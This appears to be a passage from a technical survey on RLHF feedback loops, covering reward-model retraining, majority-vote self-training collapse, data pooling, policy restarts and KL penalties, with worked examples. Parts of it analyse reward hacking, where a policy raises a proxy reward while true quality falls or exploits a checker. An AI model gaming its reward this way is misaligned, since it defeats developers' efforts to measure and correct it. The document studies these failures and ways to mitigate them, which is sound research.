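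Retraining would correct the judge that undervalues explanations, because a few explanations still reach the raters. The accurate judge is the stable one here, so closing the stability gap would make the answers worse. Without a KL penalty, the policy would never explain, and retraining would have no data to correct the first judge's score of 0, so that judge would be stable as well as optimal.

With preference labels, the easy data are comparisons with a clear winner. Suppose one answer is truly 5 points better than another on the Bradley–Terry scale, the two are equally likely under the reference policy, and λ = 1. If the reward model scores them g points apart, the policy writes the better one with probability q = 1/(1 + e^{−g}), and a share m = 2q(1 − q) of the pairs contain one of each. The average log loss (the negative logarithm of the probability given to the actual label) is

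(1 − m)·ln 2 + m·[ln(1 + e^{−g}) + 0.0067g].

The first term comes from pairs of identical answers, where either label is equally likely. At the true gap, g = 5, nearly all pairs are identical and the loss is 0.68. The loss is lowest, at 0.54, when the gap is about 1.2. The reward model that minimises the loss therefore understates the difference in quality, and the policy writes the worse answer 23% of the time instead of 0.7%. These bad answers lower the loss because they create comparisons that are easy to predict. The same problem could affect methods that minimise the performative loss directly, such as the bilevel algorithm of Zeng, Bhatt and colleagues.

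The environment reading also has an objective gap. Its optimum is the policy that scores highest under the reward that policy itself induces. In Chen and Huang's simulation, this was the most repetitive policy.

### When a higher score means a worse policy

The preference gap can exist even if the reward never changes. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, derive an identity for what happens when training optimises one reward and people care about another. Let r be the proxy, meaning the reward that training optimises, and let r* be the true reward. The optimal policy π_r multiplies the reference probability of each response by

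w(y) = exp(r(y)/λ) / Z.

The true reward gained is then

E_{π_r}[r*] − E_{π_ref}[r*] = Cov_{π_ref}(r*, w).

To prove this, we rewrite the average of r* under π_r as the average of w·r* under π_ref. Since w averages to 1 under π_ref, the left-hand side is by definition the covariance of w and r* under π_ref.

Training lowers the average true reward exactly when true reward covaries negatively with the proxy's reweighting w under the reference policy π_ref. The average proxy reward can never fall, because w rises with the proxy reward r. Monteiro Paes and colleagues show that the proxy's gain equals the KL penalty weight λ times the sum of the KL divergences in the two directions between the trained policy π_r and π_ref. A rising training score is therefore no evidence that the true reward is rising.

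When λ is large, w is close to 1 + (r − r̄)/λ, where r̄ is the proxy's average, so the true gain is about Cov(r*, r)/λ. Any proxy that correlates positively with true reward then helps. When λ is small, the exponential gives most of the weight to the highest-scoring responses, so a good overall correlation no longer guarantees a gain in true reward.

For example, suppose the reference policy writes a plain answer 50% of the time, a good one 49% of the time and an exploit 1% of the time. The true rewards for these answers are 0, 1 and −2, while the proxy rewards are 0, 1 and 2. Under this policy, the correlation between the two rewards is 0.73.

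| KL weight λ | Share of exploits | Gain in proxy reward | Gain in true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.3% | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 3.9% | 0.27 | 0.15 |
| 0.5 | 11.7% | 0.50 | 0.07 |
| 0.2 | 75.1% | 1.24 | −1.72 |

Since the covariance involves only the reference policy, developers can estimate it before training. In experiments on summarisation and safety, estimates of the proxy's gain usually settled with fewer than a thousand samples per prompt, though more slowly when λ was small. Estimating the true gain also requires a trustworthy rating of each sample, and the samples may miss rare responses. In this example, a hundred samples would contain no exploit 37% of the time.

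Monteiro Paes and colleagues also prove that averaging n reward models reduces the loss of true reward at a rate of 1/√n if the models' errors on each response average to zero. If every model overrates long answers, averaging preserves that bias. They leave systematic bias to future work.

If an adaptive loop reaches a fixed point without changing its KL reference, the identity holds with the converged reward r_π in place of r. The convergence theorems give conditions under which r_π stops changing, but they don't determine the sign of the covariance.

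### A loop that settles on a stable bias

An affine loop can turn a small bias in the labels into a large one and still satisfy every condition for convergence. Suppose that a judge scores an answer by adding w_q times its quality to w_l times its length, with both measured in standard deviations. Before the policy influences them, labellers give quality a weight of 1 and length a weight of 0.3, perhaps because long answers look thorough. This is the stable signal. The feedback strength is 0 on quality and 0.8 on length, because reading longer answers makes the labellers expect them. Refitting gives

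w_q ← 1 + 0·w_q

w_l ← 0.3 + 0.8·w_l.

This is a case of Hardt's affine recursion. Its largest feedback strength is 0.8, which is below 1, so the weights converge to a fixed point from any starting point. The fixed point is 1 for quality and 0.3/(1 − 0.8) = 1.5 for length. Starting from zero, the weight on length rises to 0.3, 0.54, 0.73, 0.89 and 1.01 over the first five steps.

Under the stable signal, a concise answer with quality 2 and length 1 scores 2.3, while a padded one with quality 1 and length 2 scores 1.6. The padded answer scores higher under the converged judge, 4 to 3.5. The order reverses at the fifth refit, when the weight on length passes 1.

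Now suppose readers value quality minus length, because padding wastes their time. If quality and length are independent and normally distributed under the reference policy, the KL-regularised optimum raises each average by its reward weight divided by λ. The true gain is therefore (w_q − w_l)/λ, which is 0.7/λ after the first refit but −0.5/λ at the fixed point, so the covariance changes sign as the loop converges.

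Feedback alone would not have caused this, because if labellers had no initial preference for length, the same feedback would multiply any weight on length by 0.8 each round, and the weight would fade to zero. But with a stable preference of 0.3, the feedback makes that preference five times as large. Hardt's definition of a stable signal requires only that the signal not depend on the deployed model, so it may include a shared bias toward long answers as well as quality.

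Hardt's methods for controlling feedback reduce the amplification but leave the original bias. With a penalty of weight δ on the size of the scores, the ratio of length to quality at the fixed point is 0.3(1 + δ)/(0.2 + δ). This ratio is 0.5 at δ = 1 and stays above 0.3 however large δ is. Rescaling the weights to a total length of 1 after each round gives a ratio of about 0.8. His theorem on rescaling when feedback varies by direction doesn't apply, because it requires the feedback to leave the direction of the stable signal unchanged.

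The labels in this loop contain the error, so a judge that fits them perfectly reproduces it, and more varied answers would not fix that. In alignment collapse, by contrast, the error persists because the policy never writes the answers that would expose it.

### Majority votes

In majority-vote training, the reward can reach its maximum while accuracy falls. A model answers the same question several times, and each response earns 1 if its final answer is the most common one and 0 otherwise. The reward depends on the policy but is computed without reference to the correct answer.

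In March 2026, He and colleagues published a theorem about this loop. Let p be the probability that the policy gives the majority answer to a question. The theorem assumes that the majority answer never changes and that learning is effective, which it defines only as p rising in every round. That definition doesn't guarantee that p converges to 1, because a rising sequence can have a lower limit. The proof uses a stronger condition, that every update moves p at least a fixed fraction η of the way to the optimum of the KL-regularised problem. Under these conditions, p converges geometrically to 1, so in the limit the policy gives only the initial majority answer.

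An update that reaches the optimum multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^{1/λ}. At λ = 1, an answer that starts at 40% rises to 64%, 83% and 93% over three rounds. Eventually, each round multiplies the remaining error by about e^{−1/λ}, or 0.37 at λ = 1. He and colleagues state this rate in their theorem, but their proof gives it only for updates that reach the optimum. With partial updates, the guaranteed factor is close to 1 − η(1 − e^{−1/λ}), so halving the error takes about 11 rounds at η = 0.1 and λ = 1. As with the power sharpening in the previous section, the result doesn't depend on whether the favoured answer is correct.

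The policy is deterministic only in its final answer. Under the theorem, the different texts leading to that answer keep their original relative frequencies. This holds for exact updates because they multiply the probability of each of those texts by the same factor, but gradient steps on a network's shared weights may change the proportions.

He and colleagues checked the assumptions on four mathematics problems, sampling 1,024 responses per step. The majority answer never changed, and its share of responses rose from 7–15% at the first step to at least 98.5% after 50 steps. Their ordinary training runs sampled only eight responses per question, so chance affects the majority vote much more in those runs.

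*The Race Is Decided Early!* (Hwang, Park and colleagues, 2026) shows that chance can determine the winner. In its simulation of a question with ten options and two close leaders, which also used eight responses per step, the runner-up won 30% of the runs. Such upsets become less likely with a larger initial gap or smaller training steps. In a network, updates to the trailing answers also move the two leaders, because all the answers share weights. This can make the runner-up win even without sampling noise. In the question sets trained for 300 steps, an answer reached 95% on 1,792 questions, and none of those questions later changed its answer. The theorem's description of the limit therefore seems right for such questions, but the winner need not be the answer that was most probable at the start.

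He and colleagues also ran a separate experiment with a fixed reward. They sampled eight responses to each of 1,024 prompts, computed the majority votes once, and used them for all 1,024 gradient updates. The vote reward reached 1.0, while accuracy on three sets of competition problems (AIME24, AIME25 and AMC23) fell to zero. They say this confirms that training can reach the optimum for a fixed vote reward. The fall to zero accuracy doesn't follow from the theorem, because a policy that always gave its initial majority answers would still get some problems right. The experiment was deliberately extreme, and so many updates on old samples probably damaged the model's general ability.

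Ordinary runs, which recompute votes from the current policy, failed more slowly. On about 17,000 problems, Qwen3-1.7B-Base at first matched or beat a copy trained on correct answers. Later the vote reward kept rising while test accuracy fell. Nearly every setting He and colleagues tried eventually led to a decline, and the most stable lasted about 1,000 steps. A small KL penalty delayed the collapse by only about 40 steps. Collapse came sooner with more sampled responses, within 220 steps at 16 responses and within 180 at 32, while runs with eight or fewer stayed stable for the whole pass through the data. With more responses, the majority more reliably reflects what the model currently favours, which brings the loop closer to the theorem's assumptions but no closer to correct answers.

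A training run can avoid collapse and still settle into rewarding wrong answers without correcting them. *TRUER* (2026) audited training on MATH500 and found that the vote reward agreed with correctness for 94.67% of responses at the start and 94.21% at the end. Most of the disagreements were wrong answers that earned a reward, and these made up 82% of the errors in the final stretch.

### When the initial majority is right

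Convergence improves accuracy on a question if the answer that wins the vote is correct. If training on one question doesn't affect the model's answers to others, then, as with sharpening, average accuracy rises only when the share of questions where a correct answer wins is higher than the model's initial accuracy.

Agreement among responses gives some indication of whether the majority answer is correct. *RESTRAIN* (2025) reports that, for a trained Qwen3-4B-Base model, the chance that the majority answer is correct falls almost linearly as it receives fewer votes. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that wrong majority answers are much more common on harder benchmarks, and that giving verified responses more weight can change which answer wins.

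Results from He and colleagues suggest that training set size also matters. Over 600 steps, runs on 32 or 128 problems stayed stable, while runs on 512 or more declined. Training on the 40 problems of AMC23 improved accuracy on both AMC23 and AIME24. Accuracy on both tests also improved after training on 32 problems chosen because their initial majority answers were almost all wrong, even though the majority answers on those problems were soon always wrong. They explain that a small set changes the model locally without shifting its general behaviour. That may explain why the runs avoided collapse, but it doesn't explain why accuracy improved on other problems.

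*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) offers an explanation for the improvement in larger batches. Each update sums the gradients from many questions, and at practical batch sizes a question's own gradient accounted for less than 1% of the change in its output. Wrong votes therefore do little harm if their errors point in unrelated directions, because the errors largely cancel while the correct signal accumulates. On five models, the expected update from majority votes pointed in the same direction as the update from correct answers, to within measurement error. The batch update was still expected to make correct answers more likely on 82% of 76 questions where the majority was wrong.

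This account also fits a result that we can't explain by treating each question separately. Wilson and colleagues cite earlier work in which majority-vote training raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's majority answers on MATH-500 from 66.4% to 85.2%. If the model's answers to each question had only converged to their initial majority, that accuracy would not have changed.

The errors cancel only if they have no common pattern. If 30% of correct labels flip at random, the expected update shrinks to 1 − 2 × 0.3 = 40% of its size but keeps its direction. Wilson and colleagues instead flipped the same share by a rule, reversing the labels of the longest correct and shortest incorrect responses, and the update no longer pointed in the right direction. A learned reward model also fell measurably short. The bias towards length in the affine example follows a pattern too, so larger batches would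 not remove it.

Their equivalence is also local. It held at every checkpoint they examined, yet the run trained on correct answers still finished ahead on held-out problems. They expect majority votes to fail on widely shared misconceptions and on questions that training revisits until the errors accumulate. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that training turned an initially correct majority into reliably correct answers on some AMC problems, while performance declined on others in the same test set. The paper attributes the decline to repeated reinforcement of wrong majorities.

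He et al. propose a test of whether a model's confidence tracks correctness well enough for training to help. They run majority-vote training and count the steps until the vote reward agrees with correctness on less than 1% of responses. Across seven models, those that took more steps to reach this point also gained more from ordinary training on correct answers. They say the test needs no correct answers, but measuring agreement with correctness requires them.

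### When outside labels enter

Outside labels can make the end point independent of the model's initial errors. Hardt proves this for a language model retrained by imitation on a mixture of its own text and text from a fixed source. Each round t multiplies the model's distance from the source's distribution by 1 − u_t, where u_t is the share of that round's data that comes from the source. A model that doesn't already match the source converges to it if and only if some u_t equals 1 or the shares have an infinite sum. The result assumes that the model fits the training distribution exactly in each round and that every relevant context stays in the data.

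Correcting 10% of the remaining error each round removes about 90% of the initial error in 22 rounds. Correcting shares of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on also shrinks the error toward zero, because the shares have an infinite sum. Shares of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on have a finite sum, and with them at least half of the initial error always remains.

Keeping all the old data slows convergence. If every round adds r units of outside data and g units of generated data to a growing pool, and both cover the same contexts in the same proportions, the error after t rounds is proportional to t^{−r/(r+g)}. If 10% of the added data comes from outside, halving the error takes about 1,000 times as many rounds.

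For a judge, the outside labels must also be free of the bias that developers want to remove. Suppose that a share u of the labels in the quality-and-length loop comes from raters who ignore length and whom the policy doesn't influence. If the judge fits the average of the two groups, its weight on length settles at

0.3(1 − u) / (1 − 0.8(1 − u)).

With 10% of such labels, the weight falls from 1.5 to 0.96, and with 50% to 0.25. If the outside raters share the original preference of 0.3 but are unaffected by the feedback, the weights are 1.07 and 0.5. Replacing all the labels with theirs would still leave a weight of 0.3.

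Easily checked answers are another source of correction. He and colleagues tested self-verification on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. Finding a solution is hard, but checking one takes only arithmetic. The reward's agreement with correctness fell around step 200 as the policy exploited the check, then recovered and stayed above 50%, while true performance kept rising. Even here, the benefit depended on whether the model could follow the checking instructions. An instruction-tuned model went from above 60% accuracy to over 80% with either of two checking prompts, but the base model succeeded with only one of them.

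## Which changes to the training loop restore a guarantee?

Developers can restore a convergence guarantee by adding data that the policy doesn't influence or by regularising more heavily, though both changes usually move the point where the loop settles. They can also accept a weaker guarantee, for a mixture of models instead of a single one. In language models, the change with the best experimental support is to label the current policy's answers in each round, keep all the old labels, and restart the policy from the same checkpoint, but the theory behind it is only partial.

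### Diluting the feedback with outside data

Adding training data from a fixed source lowers the sensitivity ε. If a share u of each round's data comes from such a source, only the remaining 1 − u depends on the deployed model, so the sensitivity falls to (1 − u)ε. The contraction theorem then applies when (1 − u)εL/m is below 1.

In the answer-length loop, a feedback strength of 1.2 made the answers grow without limit. Suppose half the labels come from raters who always favour 100-word answers. Refitting then gives φ ← 1 + 0.6φ, with φ in hundreds of words, and the loop settles at 250 words. Growth stays bounded if these raters supply more than one sixth of the labels, but at 20% the answers still reach 2,500 words.

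When a language model is retrained on a mixture of its own text and outside text, Hardt's result from the previous section means that each round multiplies the remaining error by s, the share of the text that the model generated. After t rounds, a fraction sᵗ of the initial error remains, exactly as if the feedback strength were s. At s = 0.9, about 12% remains after 20 rounds.

If developers keep all the old data, with the same share of generated text, the error after t rounds falls only as about t^(−0.1). The current model already matches the pool it was trained on, so only new outside text changes it, and that text makes up a smaller fraction of the growing pool each round. If every round adds as much data as the initial pool held, 77% of the error remains after 20 rounds, and reducing it to 12% would take about two billion rounds.

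### What unlimited data hide

Hardt's formulas leave out sampling error, which can reverse the comparison. When s = 1, the model trains only on its own text, and under the formulas it never changes. A real model would drift because each round fits a finite sample.

Suppose a model estimates an average from one batch of real data, and the estimate has variance v. If each later round replaces the data with a batch of the same size from the latest model, the variance grows by v per round without limit. If the model keeps every batch, the kth batch changes the average by only 1/k of that batch's sampling error, and the total variance, v(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …), stays below 1.65v. If each round replaces the data but draws 10% of the new batch from the real source, the variance levels off at about 5.3v. *Context Collapse* (2026) proves that the error in linear regression also diverges when each round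 replaces the data, but not when the model keeps all of it. *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (2026) shows that repeated Gaussian estimation can avoid collapse even as the real share of the data shrinks to zero.

Keeping generated data therefore limits new sampling errors but preserves existing bias. It makes sense when the first model was trained on good data, but much less when that model needs correcting.

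Small samples also lose rare cases. If one outside example in 10,000 shows a certain kind of answer, a round with 1,000 outside examples has a 90% chance of missing it. *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (2026) estimates the probability of such losses when each model trains on fixed quotas of fresh data and its predecessor's outputs.

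Experiments give no reason to treat a 10% share of outside data as safe. In *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026), generators retrained with 10% fresh data drifted further from the true distribution as errors accumulated. *Characterizing Model Behavior Under Synthetic Data Training* (2025) found that performance held up when 10–20% of the data were synthetic, but tested only one to three rounds. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites a theoretical result by Dohmatob and colleagues in which collapse persists even when real and synthetic data are mixed.

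Outside data dilutes a judge's whole response to the policy only if both the answers and the labels come from outside. If independent raters label the policy's own answers, the labelling standard stops responding to the policy, but the policy still determines which answers the raters see. In the worst case at λ = 0.0001, where the policy's sensitivity reaches its 1/(2λ) bound of 5,000, a judge with s_judge = 1 would need outside answers and labels for more than 99.99% of its training set.

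### Pooled labels and restarted policies

The study of iterated RLHF by Wolf and colleagues is probably the most thorough test of retained data and policy restarts. It used prompts from AlpacaFarm, a benchmark for simulating human feedback. The policy was a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, first fine-tuned on example answers. A reward model with 7 billion parameters stood in for human labellers, and its score, the gold reward, also served as the measure of true quality.

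Each experiment had four rounds, each with 1,000 newly labelled pairs of answers. The retrained reward model had 70 million parameters in the main runs and 160 million in others, far fewer than the gold model. Nearly all configurations ran with eight random seeds, and one ran with four.

Training the reward model on all labels so far gave the highest gold rewards, most clearly when the policy was between 50 and 200 nats of KL divergence from its starting point. Training on a constant-size sample of labels from all rounds did only slightly better than using the latest labels alone. In the first round, the gold reward fell below zero once the policy had moved more than about 200 nats. By the fourth round, it stayed positive at such distances however the labels were combined.

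Wolf and colleagues also combined the reward models from different rounds by averaging their scores, taking the lowest score or averaging their weights. With 70 million parameters, none of these methods clearly beat using the latest reward model. With 160 million, by the fourth round, averaging the scores and taking the lowest score both came close to the results of pooling.

Restarting the policy from the supervised model in every round worked best. Policies carried forward from the previous round over-optimised again in the second round, and their average gold reward never rose above zero in the third and fourth. Runs that used the same data sampling but restarted the policy improved every time. Wolf and colleagues attribute the difference to falling entropy, since long optimisation had reduced the variety of the policy's answers and left it few alternatives to learn from. Restarting partway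 between the previous round's starting and final weights improved results on average, but the most over-optimised seeds did not recover.

Gains levelled off after three rounds. Even with pooling and restarts, the reward model's scores again diverged from the gold model's when the policy moved far from its starting point.

Keeping old data helps in these results but dramatically slows convergence in Hardt's, because the labels come from different sources. Hardt's model learns to reproduce its own earlier text, so the old data contain its old errors. In the experiments of Wolf and colleagues, the policy writes the answers but the gold model labels every pair, so the generated share of the labels is zero and an answer from a poor policy still has a correct label. After one round with unlimited data, a flexible enough reward model would match the gold model on every answer in the data. The remaining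 errors come from small samples, unlabelled answers and a small reward model. Pooling reduces the first two, because the final reward model trains on 4,000 pairs instead of 1,000, including answers that the latest policy no longer writes.

### What pooling and restarts repair

Restarts meet the predictor reading's requirement that the same reward model always lead to the same data. Pooling changes the learner, and its effect depends on the sign of the feedback. If the judge in the answer-length loop fits all the labels so far, its tth refit multiplies the distance from the fixed point by 1 − (1 − b)/t. At b = −1, where ordinary retraining alternated forever between 0 and 100 words, the loop reaches 50 words at the second refit and stays there. The loop converges for any b below 1, with the distance shrinking roughly as t^(−(1−b)). At b = 0.9, this rate is t^(−0.1), the same as in Hardt's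 pool. At b = 1.2, the answers still grow without limit, but the distance now grows only as t^0.2.

Another experiment shows that the combination can limit a policy's improvement. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) studies unwanted biases that RLHF amplifies. In each round, GPT-4.1 ranked four answers to each of 2,560 new prompts, all sampled from the best policy so far. The round then trained a new reward model on the old data plus these rankings and restarted the policy from the initial model. Early rounds pushed the share of biased answers towards 100%. Later rounds suppressed this increase, but the policy's win rate then improved less.

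The bias shrank somewhat accidentally. Nearly all the new answers were biased, so most new comparisons were between two biased answers, which diluted the older pairs in which only the preferred answer had the bias. This could happen without the rankings penalising the bias.

Pooling also appears to work for reward models in production. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a chat system whose developers retrained its reward models on a growing collection of preference data. Between the September and December 2024 versions, accuracy on the full evaluation set rose from 65.2% to 74.6% for static chats and from 57.3% to 65.0% for interactive ones. Each new batch of data mainly improved predictions for that batch and did little for earlier ones. These figures measure how well the reward models predict preferences, not whether the policies converged.

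### The price of a stronger penalty

A heavier KL penalty makes the policy respond less to the reward, which restores the assumption that feedback is weak. It also moves the fixed point towards the reference policy. Suppose a trait of the policy's answers is normally distributed with variance 1, and let θ be its mean minus the reference policy's mean. If the judge's reward is φ per unit of the trait and the KL penalty has weight λ, the optimal policy has θ = φ/λ. Suppose refitting the judge gives φ = 1 + 0.5θ. Each round then multiplies the distance from the fixed point by 0.5/λ, and the fixed point is θ = 1/(λ − 0.5).

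| KL weight λ | Distance is multiplied each round by | θ at the fixed point |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.83 | 10 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 0.22 |

The stable signal assigns a value of 1 to each unit, so the last column also shows the reward gained under that signal. Raising λ from 1 to 5 makes each round five times as effective at removing error but reduces that gain by 89%. If the signal is itself a bias, however, a smaller θ is better.

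The KL penalties used in practice are too small for the worst-case guarantee. With pairs of answers and s_judge = 1, the guarantee needs λ above 1, which is 10,000 times the weight that Wolf and colleagues used. Some developers use no KL penalty. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) cites a successful large-scale run without one by Hu and colleagues, but that run's rewards came from fixed rules, so there was no adaptive reward to stabilise. The same paper calls the penalty a last-resort hedge, because it limits how far the policy can exploit a wrong reward but does not correct the reward itself.

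A penalty on the reward model's scores also helps when the feedback strength changes from round to round, as Hardt proves for affine responses. If the absolute value of the feedback strength always stays below 1 + δ by a fixed margin, the influence of the starting point fades geometrically. Two judges with different starting points therefore converge to the same path, although they may never settle because their target keeps moving. If the signal and the feedback repeat in a cycle, the judge approaches one particular cycle.

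### When the reference policy moves

The guarantee depends on keeping the reference policy fixed. If each round's policy becomes the next round's reference, the update in the example above is θ ← θ + (1 + 0.5θ)/λ. Each round then multiplies the difference between two runs by 1 + 0.5/λ, which is above 1 at every λ, so no penalty is heavy enough to make the runs converge. Even without the feedback term 0.5θ, θ would grow by 1/λ in every round.

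*TPMM-DPO* (2026) warns of the same problem in iterated DPO, where the policy from one round usually becomes the reference for the next. If noisy preferences have distorted that policy, the distortion enters the next round's objective and may grow.

Resetting the reference can nevertheless produce better policies. With a fixed reward, t fully optimised rounds with resets have the same optimum as a single round with weight λ/t and the original reference. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) found that resets did better than a schedule that lowers the weight in this way. Its explanation is that each reset keeps the policy near the region where the reward model proved good in the previous round. So resets may help over a few rounds even though they remove the contraction that a fixed reference provides.

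### Stable mixtures from few deployments

Low external regret yields a stable mixture however the data respond, but the basic method deploys a new model in every round. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, describe an algorithm from September that can need far fewer. For a reward model with parameters φ and a convex loss, it works as follows:

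1. Start with a region that contains all the allowed reward models, and deploy one near its centre.
2. Collect the data that this model induces, and compute the average gradient g of the loss at φ. By convexity, a challenger φ′ can predict these data better than φ only if g · (φ′ − φ) is negative. Discard the challengers for which it is positive.
3. Deploy a model near the centre of the remaining region, and repeat.
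4. When the region is small enough, stop deploying and calculate a weight for each deployed model.

The challengers still in the region are those that might beat every deployed model on that model's own data. Once the region is small enough, none of them can beat all the deployed models by more than ε (here the permitted error, not the sensitivity). The minimax theorem, a basic result about two-player games, then guarantees that there is a weighted mixture of the deployed models that no challenger beats by more than ε on average. Finding the weights requires no more data.

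In the example where the data point jumps from 1 to 0 as φ reaches ½, the algorithm is bisection, deploying ½, ¼, ⅜, 7/16 and so on. After eight deployments, an equal mixture of the first and last models is stable to within 0.002. Retraining on pooled data needed 1,000 rounds to get within about 0.003.

For d parameters, the number of deployments is of order d · log(1/ε), up to further logarithmic factors. Each deployment needs on the order of 1/ε² samples, or 1/ε if the loss is strongly convex. Farina and Perdomo also prove that, when ε is below about 1/d, every method needs at least on the order of min{1/ε², d · log(1/ε)} deployments in the worst case. Gradient descent, one of the no-regret methods they analysed earlier, needs about 1/ε² deployments regardless of d. The table compares the two counts without their constants.

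| Parameters d | Permitted error ε | New algorithm | Gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 46 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 4,600 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 2,300 | 100 |
| 70 million | 0.01 | 320 million | 10,000 |

The new algorithm could suit a reward model in which only a small final layer is trained, but not one in which all the weights are trained. Each deployment means optimising a policy from its starting checkpoint, and a round took about nine GPU-hours in the experiments of Wolf and colleagues. At that rate, even 4,600 deployments would take about 40,000 GPU-hours.

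Farina and Perdomo prove that if εL/m is at most 1, where ε is again the sensitivity, the average of the mixture's parameters is itself a stable model, so developers don't need to keep the mixture. Retraining already converges when εL/m is below 1, but it slows down as the value approaches 1, while the new algorithm's deployment bound stays the same.

The guarantee of a stable mixture depends on the loss being convex. Farina and Perdomo give an example in which φ lies between 0 and 1, the data point z equals the deployed φ, and the loss is 1 − (z − φ)². Every deployed model then has a loss of 1, the highest possible, and for every mixture, some single model would have a loss at least ¼ lower on the same data. The loss of a neural reward model is not convex either, so a stable mixture may not exist for it.

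To run a mixture of reward models, developers could store one policy for each reward model and draw a policy for each conversation according to the weights, so the same question might get answers in noticeably different styles. An ensemble that averages the reward models' scores, as Wolf and colleagues did, trains a single policy against one combined reward, which the theorem doesn't cover. The theorem also requires each reward model to lead to the same data whenever developers deploy it, so the policies have to restart from the same checkpoint and the labellers' standards can't depend on what they read in earlier rounds.

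### How well is each change supported?

The table ranks the changes by how strong the evidence is for language-model rewards, strongest first. "Simulation" means a test in a small artificial environment, and "experiment" means training language models, even if another model supplies the labels.

| Change | Theorem | Simulation | Language-model experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh labels from a fixed labeller, pooled, with policy restarts | Stable mixture, for convex losses | Not needed for the ranking | Best method over four rounds in Wolf and colleagues; less bias but smaller gains in *Alignment Tampering* |
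| Heavier KL penalty, fixed reference | Contraction, for λ far above the usual values | Larger penalties settled the grid-world loop | A small penalty delayed collapse by about 40 steps in majority-vote training |
| Partial share of outside data | Exact rate for imitation with unlimited data | Errors accumulated in diffusion models at a 10% share | Text models held up for up to three rounds; no test with a retrained judge |
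| Mixture of reward models | Stable for any response, for convex losses | None | None |

The first row is listed first because of the experimental evidence, although the experiments tested the changes together. Wolf and colleagues varied pooling and restarts but never the labeller, so their results provide little evidence about labellers whose standards change with the policy. With such a labeller, pooling would also keep labels made under old standards.

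The KL penalty ranks above partial outside data because researchers have at least tried it in a loop where the reward responds to the policy. Foresighted policy optimisation and changes to the retraining interval rank between outside data and mixtures. The former has one small language-model experiment with a single run per method, and experiments on the latter have produced conflicting results. Mixtures come last despite having the most general theorem, because nobody appears to have trained a language model with one.
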